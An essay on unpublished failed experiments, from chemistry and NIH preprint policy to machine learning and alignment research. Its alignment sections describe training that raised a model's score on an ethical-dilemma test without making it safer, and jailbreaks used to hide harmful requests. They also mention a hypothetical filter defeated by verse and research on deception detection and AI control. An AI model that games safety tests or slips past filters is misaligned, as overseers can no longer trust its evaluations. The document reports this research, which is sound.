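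The Dark Reactions Project at Haverford College in Pennsylvania is a working example from chemistry. Its researchers went through old laboratory notebooks and entered nearly 4,000 reactions, including many that had failed, into a database. The reactions were attempts to grow crystals by heating ingredients with water in a sealed container. A short entry listing the ingredients, amounts, temperature, time and result can describe such an attempt almost completely.

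Raccuglia and colleagues (2016), in *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments*, trained a model on a laboratory's notebook records of failed and successful reactions, then used it to choose conditions for reactions with ingredients the laboratory had not tried. The model's choices produced the desired type of crystal 89% of the time, compared with 78% for choices based on the chemists' judgement. The result shows that unpublished notebook entries could be useful years later, but not how much the failures contributed, because the model also learned from successes.

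Most of those records came from a single laboratory doing one kind of chemistry, which made them easy to compare. People who run a database covering many laboratories have to persuade strangers to contribute and to describe their work in the same way. A company that gains when a rival wastes a year also has little reason to contribute, unless someone pays for the disclosure, as in Akcigit and Liu's scheme.

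The NIH is developing a more general system called LitCoin. As Cure's *Science Has a Problem With Unreported Findings, and NIH Is Testing Fixes* (2026) describes it, researchers will send a journal a brief abstract of what they observed. A program will then extract each claim for the author and publisher to check. If the journal accepts the paper, the claims will go into a common database that computers can search.

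LitCoin would make failures much easier to find, and an abstract takes less time than a full article. However, it keeps the journal as a gatekeeper, so a researcher who expects rejection may still not bother. A database that accepted entries directly would avoid this problem, but someone else would have to check them.

### The NIH preprint proposal

NIH (2026) announced on 3 December that it would soon issue a draft policy under which all the researchers it supports would share their results through approved preprint servers. *Plan U* (Inglis, 2019) had already proposed that all research funders require preprints, mainly to make papers free to read and to speed up research.

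The NIH has not yet published the draft, so the details may change. Quinn (2026) reports in *NIH Plans to Require Grantees to Publish Preprints of Findings* that an official told *Nature* researchers would have to post a preprint by the time they submit the paper to a journal. In *NIH Finally Gets Serious About Preprints*, Marcum (2026) also reads the plan as applying to researchers who submit a manuscript.

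Bhattacharya argues that journals never publish, or are slow to publish, a significant share of the manuscripts they receive. A preprint requirement would address both problems. Other teams could read about a null result when the paper is submitted instead of months or years later, which matters most when several groups are working on the same idea. If a journal rejected the paper, the preprint would remain public.

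The requirement would not help with studies that nobody writes up. NIH defines preprints as "complete, public drafts of scientific papers", so a researcher who has filed the data away without writing a paper has no draft to post. If the requirement begins at submission, it also misses papers that researchers finish but never send to a journal.

The later TESS cohort gives a rough idea of what this would mean. Suppose every submitted paper became public and researchers otherwise behaved as before:

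| Type of result | Published by a journal | Public under a preprint rule | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 46% | 57% | 43% |
| Significant | 75% | 92% | 8% |

Under the rule, more null results would become public, but the gap between null and significant results would grow from 29 points to 35, because researchers submit significant results more often. The rule could spare some teams from repeating failures while making the public evidence slightly more one-sided. These figures come from survey experiments, and the pattern in medical research may be different. Some of the unpublished papers may also have been available as preprints.

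The rule might persuade some researchers to write up more. Marcum, who is on the board of a group that promotes preprints, wants the NIH to rely on them when it assesses progress reports and grant applications. A null result would then count in those assessments before any journal had accepted it. Grantees already send the NIH progress reports, and asking about failed experiments there might work better than relying on preprints.

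Critics worry more about quality. Quinn quotes Elizabeth Jacobs, an emerita professor at the University of Arizona, who thinks people in the life sciences use preprints to make poor work look legitimate. That risk applies to positive results at least as much as to failures.

HHS (2026), the US health department that includes the NIH, says that its updated scientific integrity policy supports reporting all results, including null ones. This support is unlikely to change much without a deadline or a place to put the results.

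### What the next team would find

To spare anyone a repeat, a report has to be public before the next team starts. Suppose the second team of psychologists searches a year after the first team has finished its study:

| Remedy | What the second team could find | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Registration without an embargo | The plan and the researchers' names | The result, and any unregistered study |
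| Registration with a four-year embargo | Nothing yet | The whole study, until the embargo ends |
| Registry that requires results | The result, if the first team met its deadline | Most research outside clinical trials |
| Registered Report | The paper, if Stage 2 is complete | Exploratory and very quick studies |
| Journal for negative results | The paper, if the first team wrote it promptly | Studies nobody writes up or submits |
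| Preprint at submission | The paper, some months earlier than in a journal | Studies nobody writes up or submits |
| Database of short reports | A brief result, if the first team entered one | Failures nobody enters or describes clearly |

A registry that requires results comes closest to what the second team needs, because it records the study at the start and can request the outcome when it is due. For a psychology experiment, the report could be as short as the number of students, the difference in marks and the confidence interval. The Center for Open Science plans to keep developing its site for researchers to report outcomes alongside their registrations, but researchers are not required to report them.

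For unplanned laboratory work, a searchable database is probably the better choice, since there is no registration to follow up. Researchers would have to make entries as they go, while the details are fresh and a failed reaction takes only a few minutes to record.

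## Does machine learning report its failed experiments?

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns a task from data. Its experiments are even easier to record than chemical reactions because they run on computers that can save the code, settings and results automatically. But other teams can't see those records unless someone shares them. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025), a call for stricter standards in AI research, says that researchers in the field seldom publish negative results, but it gives no count.

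### What a failed experiment looks like

Most machine learning papers propose a new method and compare it with a baseline, an existing method that does the same job. The simplest failure is a new method that doesn't beat the baseline. *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* (2025), a volume from a workshop on negative results published in Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, includes several. In one, large forecasting models meant to work on many kinds of data did consistently worse than simple linear formulas on data from cloud computing. In another, neural networks that researchers had trained to classify maps of connections in the brain stayed accurate even when the maps had no connections left.

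Other experiments fail during training. A neural network learns by adjusting its internal numbers in steps meant to reduce its error. If the steps are too large, the error grows and the training run diverges. In a toy model with a single number *x* and an error of *x*², each step subtracts the slope of the error, 2*x*, multiplied by a step size. With a step size of 0.1, *x* shrinks by a fifth each time, and 20 steps bring it from 1 to about 0.01. With a step size of 1.1, *x* flips sign and grows by a fifth each time, reaching about 38 after 20 steps. A researcher who saw only the second run might abandon a model that would have worked with a smaller step size. Lee likewise notes that a computation that didn't converge may reflect only a choice of implementation.

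A third kind of failure looks like a success until someone compares the methods fairly. Researchers usually tune a new method by trying many settings and keeping the best. Suppose a new method and a baseline are equally good, both scoring 80% on average with a standard deviation of about one point across settings. If the researchers try 50 settings for their own method and one for the baseline, their best score will average about 82.2% and beat the baseline 98% of the time. If they also try 50 settings for the baseline, the average gain disappears.

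The usual measures of publication bias fit machine-learning experiments poorly. Inception cohorts need a list of planned studies, but AI conferences and journals don't require preregistration, as Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams point out. Funnel plots need standard errors and z-curve needs p-values, but many machine-learning papers give a table of scores, sometimes without stating how many runs each score comes from. It is also unclear what to count as a study. If a researcher tries 200 settings and reports only the one that worked, the other 199 could count as unreported experiments or as part of a single reported study.

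### Weak baselines in research on fluids

The most detailed evidence comes from one area of machine learning. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews attempts to use machine learning to solve the equations that describe fluids and related physical systems. Standard methods solve these equations approximately, often by dividing space into a grid. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Researchers hope a neural network can produce a good enough answer much faster.

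McGreivy and Hakim searched for every article, up to April 2023, that used machine learning to solve such an equation and compared its speed with a standard method's. They found 82. In 76 of these (93%), the researchers claimed to beat the standard method. In four they reported doing worse, and in the other two the results were similar or mixed.

A claim that a method is faster means little unless the comparison is fair, so McGreivy and Hakim checked each of the 76 against two rules. Researchers should compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and they should compare the new method with a standard one that is efficient for the equation being solved.

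Researchers can easily break the first rule without noticing. Suppose a standard method takes 100 seconds to simulate a flow on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, with an error of 0.1%. A neural network trained on the results takes one second, with an error of 6%, and the researchers report that it is 100 times faster. But the standard method can also trade accuracy for speed. On a grid of 8 by 8 cells, it has 64 times fewer cells to update and, because larger cells usually allow longer time steps, about eight times fewer steps to take. It therefore runs about 500 times faster than on the original grid, finishing in about 0.2 seconds. If its error is now also 6%, the network is five times slower than the standard method at the same accuracy.

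Researchers break the second rule when they choose a slow standard method as the baseline although a much faster one exists. One team used a program written for two dimensions as the baseline for a one-dimensional problem. Choosing well takes expertise that many machine-learning researchers lack, and even specialists can find it hard to predict which method will be fastest for a given equation.

Of the 76 articles that claimed a win, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule. Another two were doubtful, and 14 made a fair comparison. McGreivy and Hakim counted a rule as satisfied when they were unsure, so the true share of weak baselines may be higher. The articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller improvements.

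McGreivy and Hakim then repeated the comparisons from ten articles with stronger baselines. These are five of them:

| Citations by July 2023 | Original result for machine learning | Result against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 941 | Up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| 911 | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| 429 | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| 230 | Up to 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
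| 2 | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

In seven of the ten cases, the stronger baseline beat the machine-learning method, which means that results published as successes were failures by the standard their authors had chosen. The ten were mostly highly cited articles on simpler problems, so the same proportion may not hold for the rest.

Such a failure never enters the file drawer, and a cohort study that checked only whether each experiment led to a paper would count it as reported. It may also waste more of other people's time than an unpublished failure, because reading about a thousandfold gain in speed gives a team a good reason to build on the idea, which they would have no particular reason to try if they had found nothing about it.

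### Are negative results missing as well?

McGreivy and Hakim also looked for signs that researchers leave out negative results. In a random sample of articles on solving equations with machine learning, they found 232 whose abstracts described experimental results as positive or negative. Of these, 220 (95%) mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both kinds and none mentioned only negative ones. The 95% figure is close to the 94% of statistical abstracts in political science that report a significant result, though the two percentages measure different things.

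Some of the selective reporting was visible within articles. Researchers gave running times for some equations but not others, or compared their method with a strong baseline in the main text and a weak one in the abstract. Some methods that had worked well on one equation did worse when later researchers tried them on others, which suggests that unsuccessful tests had gone unreported.

In another comparison, McGreivy and Hakim looked at physics-informed neural networks, which are much slower than standard methods at this kind of problem. They argue that researchers who use these networks know this. In a random sample of 60 articles that applied them to fluids, only five mentioned their relative speed in the abstract and only seven mentioned it anywhere. Among the 76 articles that claimed to beat standard methods, 61 mentioned relative speed in the abstract.

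This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the 76 articles had to compare speeds to be included and the other 60 did not. Some researchers may also have left out the slowness because they thought it was well known or because they cared about something else. Still, a newcomer could read most of the 60 articles without learning that a standard method would solve the problem faster.

McGreivy and Hakim acknowledge that they have evidence of biased reporting but no proof. Their review covers only fluids and closely related problems, and they don't know whether other areas of scientific machine learning are as bad. They attribute the bias partly to good intentions, since people who want to find uses for machine learning are less interested in reporting where it is useless. Researchers' jobs and funding may also depend on the belief that machine learning works.

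They recommend that journals reject papers for unfair comparisons but not for failing to beat a baseline. They also want funders to pay scientists to set unsolved problems with a clear test of success, as in the CASP contest for predicting protein shapes. Researchers would then no longer choose the baselines they try to beat. Unsuccessful attempts would still go unreported unless the organisers published every entry.

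### Where researchers can publish a failure

In *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, Karl and colleagues (2024) argue for publishing more failures. They think predictive performance alone is a poor measure of a paper's worth, and that judging papers by it makes the field less efficient and gives researchers the wrong incentives. A reasonable objection is that there are countless ways to build a method that doesn't work, and most of them wouldn't interest readers.

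The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP invites reports of failed experiments in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Its organisers particularly want failures of methods that many practitioners would think reasonable to try, with some explanation of what went wrong. They also welcome simple baselines that do suspiciously well, and evidence that a published result changes with the hardware or the random numbers used at the start of training. For the 2026 workshop, planned for late October in Budapest, they invited authors to nominate the work that had reported the original positive result, so that both sides could discuss it. This could tell the people most likely to build on the original method about a failure.

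The *Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP* is small and isn't growing. Its archive page lists 15 to 26 items a year from 2020 to 2025, apparently counting each volume's front matter as an item. In 2025 the organisers considered 25 papers and accepted 16, according to ACL's *The 5th Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP* (2025). Accepting all 25 would have made little difference to the field. As with the TESS experiments, the problem seems to be that too few people are willing to write up a failure, perhaps because a four-page workshop paper earns little credit.

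The other main series is I Can't Believe It's Not Better. Its organisers, ICBINB, also run a monthly seminar about what goes on behind published research. ICLR's *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* (2026), an April workshop on the limits of large language models, lists 36 papers in its programme, while papers.cool's *ICLR.2026* lists 5,357 for the main conference. NeurIPS's *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Better (ICBINB)* (2026), another workshop in the series, will take place on 11 December, with about 30 papers on failures of AI in biology.

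These numbers don't measure how many negative results the field publishes. Papers at the main conferences can include negative results too, and the workshops accept some positive ones. For example, one paper in the 2025 volume reports better recognition of emotion in speech than earlier studies.

Researchers who want to challenge someone else's result have a few outlets. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams mention a Reproducibility Challenge that began in 2018 and a NeurIPS conference workshop that ran a contest to debunk common beliefs about neural networks. NeurIPS also hosted workshops for preregistered experiments in 2020 and 2021. All of these drew few submissions compared with the main conferences.

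### Cheap to repeat and cheap to report

Many machine-learning experiments take little work to repeat, so hiding a failure does less harm. If a repeat would take another team only ten hours, a report that takes two hours to write is worthwhile only if it has at least a one-in-five chance of preventing that repeat. For the 300-hour study in the earlier example, one in 150 was enough. But a researcher whose computer has already saved the code and settings might need only ten minutes to add a sentence of explanation and post them. A one-in-60 chance of preventing the ten-hour repeat would then be enough.

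Checking a suspicious result also takes less work than in most sciences. Two researchers, McGreivy and Hakim, reran comparisons from ten articles. In cancer biology, the Center for Open Science spent eight years trying to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers and managed to repeat 50 of them, according to Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams. When code is available, later researchers can sometimes uncover a failure that the original team never reported.

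Slow publication is a particular problem in machine learning, where an experiment can take a week but a conference takes months to review the paper. The field is also crowded, and Lee cites figures showing that submissions to ICLR rose from roughly 7,000 in 2024 to nearly 20,000 in 2026. The number of experiments may have grown more slowly, because language models have also made papers easier to write. A short note posted the day an experiment fails would help other teams more than a polished workshop paper.

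None of this applies to the largest training runs, which cost far more than a university can afford. The few organisations that could repeat a failed run are mostly companies competing with one another.

### What companies keep to themselves

In a 2026 preprint, John Ioannidis, who studies research practices at Stanford University, and his colleagues measured how much AI companies contribute to the scientific literature. They examined all 317 AI "unicorns", private companies valued at more than $1 billion, that existed between 1998 and 2025. They searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints with a company researcher as first or corresponding author, a sign that the company had led the work. More than half of the companies had none, according to *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), an article in the newspaper China Science Daily.

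The companies had led 2,077 papers, including 688 preprints. They accounted for about one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025. The top 5% of companies received more than 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Yet only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the criteria.

The study didn't count blog posts or technical reports, which many AI companies prefer because peer review can take months or years. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, told the newspaper that the format matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or model weights (a trained model's internal numbers) for others to check its results. Many of the 317 companies probably do little research, because they build products on other companies' models. The study shows that most of these companies don't publish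 in the scientific literature, but not how many experiments they ran or how many failed.

Companies have commercial reasons not to publish their research. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, notes that drug companies can protect published findings with patents, while AI companies often gain little from disclosure. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta calls Google's 2017 paper on the design behind today's language models a cautionary tale, since Google patented parts of the technology but nobody paid it for them. Semafor reported in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* that by early 2024, leading AI firms were asking employees to keep advances secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers.

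This secrecy also makes a company's silence harder to interpret. In Akcigit and Liu's model, a long silence suggests a dead end, because a firm has to patent a success. A silent AI company may instead have found something that works and kept it secret. When a company releases a better AI model, competitors learn that something worked, but may not learn which of many changes was responsible or what else it tried and dropped.

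## Do unpublished failures cause duplicated work in alignment research?

Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend and on checking that they do. AI companies do much of this research and keep a good deal of their work secret, so unreported failures could easily be common. But nobody seems to have measured how often these failures lead other people to repeat work. There appears to be no study that follows a group of alignment projects from their start, and no survey that asks alignment researchers about repeating unreported failures. The evidence is partial, and most of it comes from researchers who chose to report a failure or from people describing their employers.

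The closest thing to a census is a count of published papers, which is now out of date. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on developing AI safely that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about better ways to train models with human feedback, and 19 were about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. None were about control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were working against its developers. By 2025, all three companies were working on control, according to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025).

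The zero for control could mean that nobody at the three companies had worked on it. It could also mean that they had tried 20 ideas, seen them all fail and published nothing, or that they had found something that worked and kept it secret. Outsiders can't tell which by counting papers, because they don't know how many projects the companies started. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out unpublished work may be a significant limitation. They wanted to help funders avoid duplicating the companies' research, but if the companies had tried 20 ideas without success, a funder who took the zero to mean that no work had been done might have paid to repeat one of them.

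### A method that lost to a simpler one

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) make a good test case, because several groups reported disappointing results with them at about the same time. An SAE is a tool for finding concepts inside a language model. As the model reads, each of its layers represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts, so a person can't read the list directly. The SAE is a small neural network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary, which it learns from examples. If the activations are *x*, the SAE's approximation is

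*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

where each *d* is a dictionary entry, each *f* is how strongly that entry is active, and *b* is a constant. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × (number of active entries)

The first part penalises an inaccurate copy, the second penalises using many entries, and *λ* sets the balance between them. Researchers hope each entry will then match one recognisable concept, such as baseball or profanity. An entry that matched deception would be very useful because developers could check whether it was active while a model answered questions.

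Nobody has a list of the concepts a model really uses, so researchers can't check the dictionary against one. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting users who ask for help with something harmful. They hid some harmful requests behind jailbreaks, wordings meant to trick a model into complying. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different collections, with different jailbreaks.

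The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, sums the results and treats a high total as a sign of harmful intent. The SAE version did the same with one or a few dictionary entries. The team expected it to handle unfamiliar prompts better, because a detector that relies on a few real concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

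The SAE-based detectors did worse than the linear probe. The team scored each detector by the probability that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (the AUROC). The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training prompts and similar new prompts, and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE entry could fit even the training prompts. About 20 entries together could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The SAE's copy of the activations had also lost relevant information, since a linear probe that read the copy scored about 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one that read the original.

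The comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs, because inspecting their entries led the team to fix a flaw in the training data, which presumably improved the linear probe too. One of the entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was responding to question marks, since only the harmless training prompts contained questions.

Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the SAEs had failed to learn the right concepts or whether harmful intent is not a simple combination of concepts. They gave basic SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, though they kept them as a tool. They reported this in an informal post because they didn't think the results suited a paper. An earlier update from the same Google DeepMind team had also included negative results and replications that fell short of the team's standard for a paper, so a count of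 papers would miss both the post and the update.

### Did the other groups waste their time?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page. For each task, they chose the best of five standard methods using one set of data and scored it on another. They then repeated this with SAE probes among the options. When data were plentiful, they chose an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than with the standard methods alone. SAEs also gave no consistent advantage when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

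A month earlier, Wu and colleagues had reported in *AxBench* (2025) that SAEs were poor at steering, which means holding the dictionary entry for a concept at a high value so that the model writes about it. Telling the model what to write about worked much better. Smith and colleagues also cite failed attempts by Farrell and colleagues to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, to detect deception.

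Little of this looks like wasteful duplication. The groups tested SAEs on different tasks, and a method that can't detect harmful intent might still be good at steering. Smith and colleagues found their own results disheartening, but were persuaded to change direction only when other groups' methods failed too. Suppose a researcher gives SAEs an even chance of being useful for such tasks and thinks each failure is twice as likely if SAEs are not useful. One failure lowers the chance to 33%, and three independent failures lower it to 11%.

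These failures were not fully independent, however. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the Google DeepMind project and the study of 113 tasks, so it is unlikely that the two projects overlapped because one team hadn't heard of the other. Both projects and *AxBench* relied mainly on SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained, so a flaw in those SAEs could have affected all three, although Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main tests with a different model and different SAEs.

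It is harder to tell whether unreported failures wasted effort before 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier papers in which SAEs had failed to help on practical tasks, which they found surprisingly few. Other groups might have had similar failures and not reported them, or they might never have run a demanding test, since most studies had measured how accurately an SAE reconstructed the activations, not whether it was useful.

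In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the paper's two lead authors, Subhash and Josh, say they repeatedly found promising results for SAEs that disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong baseline. In one test, SAE probes that used a whole passage beat ordinary methods on 19.6% of tasks when those methods read only the passage's last word or word fragment, but on 8.7% when they could use the whole passage too. As in the research on fluids, a group that had stopped at the weak baseline could have published the result as a success.

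### What happened to sparse autoencoders afterwards

Research on SAEs continued. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a large new collection of SAEs and related tools for every layer of five models. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the release that December. All six authors had also signed the post on negative results. They say they released the collection in response to a surge of work that used SAEs to study how models carry out complicated tasks.

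This is consistent with the earlier failures, which were on a different kind of task. *Position* (2025) argues that SAEs have failed when researchers already knew which concept they wanted, but have succeeded at discovering concepts researchers hadn't thought of. A linear probe needs labelled examples of harmful intent, so it can't find a problem that nobody has thought to label. That is a reasonable defence of SAEs. In reply to a similar point under Subhash and Josh's post, though, Nanda said that SAEs would still be much less useful in practice than he had hoped.

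Later work showed that one of the failures was partly due to how the researchers had used the SAEs. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose dictionary entries by checking which ones were active on forum posts that users had tagged with a topic, such as baseball. They also set the steering strength separately for each entry, whereas *AxBench* had used one strength for all. With these changes, SAEs steered almost as well as a standard method of retraining the model, though not as well as a written instruction.

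Other work has made SAEs look worse. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of what an SAE normally learns with random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. They conclude that the usual tests can't establish whether an SAE has learned anything meaningful. The earlier failures partly motivated this study, which didn't repeat the 2025 experiments.

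News of the failures also spread by word of mouth, in less detail. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* describes people saying that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't work and implying that researchers should study something else, which it calls an overcorrection. Someone who hears only that SAEs don't work can't know that they did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent but helped find a flaw in the training data.

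### Other failures that researchers reported

Anthropic reported a more worrying kind of failure in May 2026, in work by Kutasov and colleagues. To stop a model from behaving badly in a test built around ethical dilemmas, they trained it to behave well in similar dilemmas. It then did much better on the test, but no better on separate automated audits. Such training is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making the model much safer. Other training did carry over to new situations, including training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants its models to follow and on stories about AIs behaving admirably.

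If Kutasov and colleagues had run only the first test, they could have published a success. Other developers might then have adopted the same training and believed their models were safer.

Individuals report failures too. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (2025) is a short announcement by someone who spent a sabbatical learning about AI safety through independent projects. Some projects produced useful results, and the author quickly abandoned others. The author wrote up only the failures that "still have something to say", so even this unusually open researcher left some out, perhaps sensibly.

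### Why safety researchers keep quiet

Safety researchers have the usual reasons not to report failures, such as lack of time, and a few that are less common in other fields. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a blog post based partly on conversations with current and former staff of AI companies, suggests commercial motives. A company may keep a technique that makes models safer from its competitors because customers want reliable models, or because it expects stricter laws and hopes to be the first to comply.

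Those are mainly reasons to hide successes. An AI company, like a drug company, might hide a failure so that a rival wastes time on it, but embarrassment may matter more in safety research. A former policy researcher at OpenAI told the post's author that it is much harder to publish a problem without also publishing a solution. A company might also keep quiet about a technique that works but costs too much to use, because it would rather not be asked why it isn't using it.

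Current and former staff disagree about how much the companies leave unpublished. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that most of its safety work "isn't published". Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its work on the gravest risks is published, but acknowledged that other staff might feel more pressure than he does. Steven Adler, who had left OpenAI, said he had met resistance on several projects. Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in the post. Two senior researchers at Anthropic said they could choose fairly freely whether to publish, limited mostly by the effort of writing. None of them said how many of the unpublished projects had failed. The post's author thinks that ordinary reasons, such as lack of time, probably explain why most of the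 work goes unpublished, and infers that secrecy duplicates work without measuring how much.

Fear of enabling misuse is a reason to withhold results that is more specific to this field. Suppose a company finds that its filter for dangerous questions fails whenever someone asks in verse. Publishing the failure would warn other researchers not to rely on that kind of filter, but it would also show attackers how to get past it. Delaney and colleagues make a similar point about research on resisting attacks, and add that interpretability research is relatively safe to publish. Because the published SAE failures come from interpretability, they may make alignment research look more open than it is.

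A model trained on many accounts of AIs misbehaving may become more likely to misbehave, an effect the researcher Alex Turner calls self-fulfilling misalignment. Worry about this could discourage people from describing failed attempts to make a model behave, though companies could also filter such accounts out of the training data.

Much of the field's knowledge also circulates informally. For its review, Arb Research processed every alignment paper on the main preprint server and every post on the Alignment Forum, a website where many alignment researchers publish. It left out most private documents, chat groups and social media posts, and acknowledges that relying on public information makes its picture incomplete by an unknown amount. A failure described in a shared document may reach 20 people who can use the information but never appear in a search.

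Researchers who want to publish failed experiments have few suitable journals. Machine-learning conferences tend to reward better scores, and a forum post is quick but gets no formal review and earns little credit outside the field.

### Who is likely to repeat a failure

An unpublished failure causes wasteful duplication only if someone else tries the same idea and would have found a published report of the failure, believed it and changed course. Many people were working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so others would probably have tried the failed ideas that any one group didn't report. Nobody knows whether the same is true of most alignment projects. An unusual idea that occurs to one person may never occur to anyone else.

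Alignment researchers probably hear about failures more easily than most scientists do, because the field is small and many of them read the same few websites. In the earlier calculation, five teams working one after another would make about 1.2 attempts on average if each failure had an 80% chance of becoming known, and five if no failures became known. The 80% is a guess, but it may be close for a well-connected group working on a popular method. Newcomers haven't had time to make those connections and may not know what to search for.

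Company secrecy is the other likely source of repeated work. Two companies could each spend months on the same failed technique, and outside researchers could then try it a third time. A former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally between companies anyway, partly because their staff live near each other. Failures may spread this way too, but less readily because they are less interesting to talk about.

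Whether readers believe a reported failure depends on who did the work. A sceptic might suspect that a beginner's SAE failed because of a programming mistake. The Google DeepMind team had trained the SAEs itself and hoped they would succeed, so its negative result was hard to dismiss. A list of projects that a newcomer abandoned quickly is weaker evidence, though it may still contain useful warnings about methods.

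The last condition is a particular problem in AI because the models under study keep changing. A technique that asks a model to criticise its own answers might fail on a 2024 model and work on a 2026 model that is much better at criticism. A team that knew about the failure might reasonably try again. This would not be wasteful duplication, although the earlier report could still save the team time by showing what to change. Smith and colleagues say that it is extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws in SAEs from fixable ones.

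### A registry and a journal

In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Scher proposes a registry of planned safety experiments, linked to a journal that would treat them much like Registered Reports. Scher suggests that one benefit is that automated researchers could one day read thousands of minor negative results that no person would have time to read.

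Most of the proposal is about what could go wrong. A failed project is almost no evidence if readers doubt that the researchers were competent, so somebody would have to review the submissions, and the best reviewers' time might be better spent on other work. Private work would stay out of the registry. Omitting dangerous research could leave obvious gaps that point a novice towards it, though Scher thinks this argument is too broad, since it would count against any clear map of the field. The registry might also lead everyone to follow the same ideas, or it might stop them all from trying the same bad idea first.

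Scher concludes that the registry "doesn't seem like a very good idea", because it would cost a lot and probably wouldn't succeed. He suggests that respected researchers could speak up for publishing negative results, or that funders could offer small grants for writing them up. Economists who received a similar offer years after their trials had begun didn't take it up, but a grant that arrives as a project ends might work better.

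Access to the code would partly address Scher's worry about competence, because a doubtful reader could look for mistakes or rerun the experiment. The registry could also reduce the work of reviewing by accepting short records without review and leaving readers to judge them.

An alignment research journal announced in 2026 is trying to ease the shortage of reviewers. Its organisers plan to pay reviewers, name them publicly and publish the reviewers' summary of each accepted paper's contributions and shortcomings. They hope to cut the time from submission to publication to about a month.

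The journal will probably do little for failed experiments at first. It is starting with theoretical and conceptual work and related experiments, and has no immediate plans to publish replications. When a reader asked whether it would accept papers based on their experimental design, one of the organisers said that, in their personal view, this was a low priority because theoretical work is less prone to publication bias than experimental psychology. That seems right for proofs, but it is less convincing for the experiments on SAEs, where the choice of baseline could turn a failure into a success.

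Neither proposal would reveal what companies keep private. *On closed-door AI safety research* is more hopeful about the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The public description of the agreement doesn't appear to cover safety techniques, let alone failed ones. The post also suggests that independent auditors inspect unpublished safety research under confidentiality agreements. They could notice when one company had repeated another's failure, which nobody outside the companies can do now.

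### When machines try hundreds of methods

AI systems have begun to do some of this research, and they produce failures much faster than people do. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes teams of AI agents that worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The work came out of an Anthropic fellowship programme, and the agents ran on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model.

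Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a way to train a small language model, and wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing any results. After a monitoring program approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it. The agent then posted the result and code to a forum the other agents could read. Chen and colleagues included the forum so that agents would build on each other's work instead of duplicating it.

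Across all runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods. Chen and colleagues report that the agents tried 221 methods on sycophancy, and that the best closed 26% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. Nearly all the others were failures or steps towards something better. Within a run, there was almost no file drawer, because every scored method went into the shared record. Agents also wrote each description before the result existed, so they couldn't change their account afterwards.

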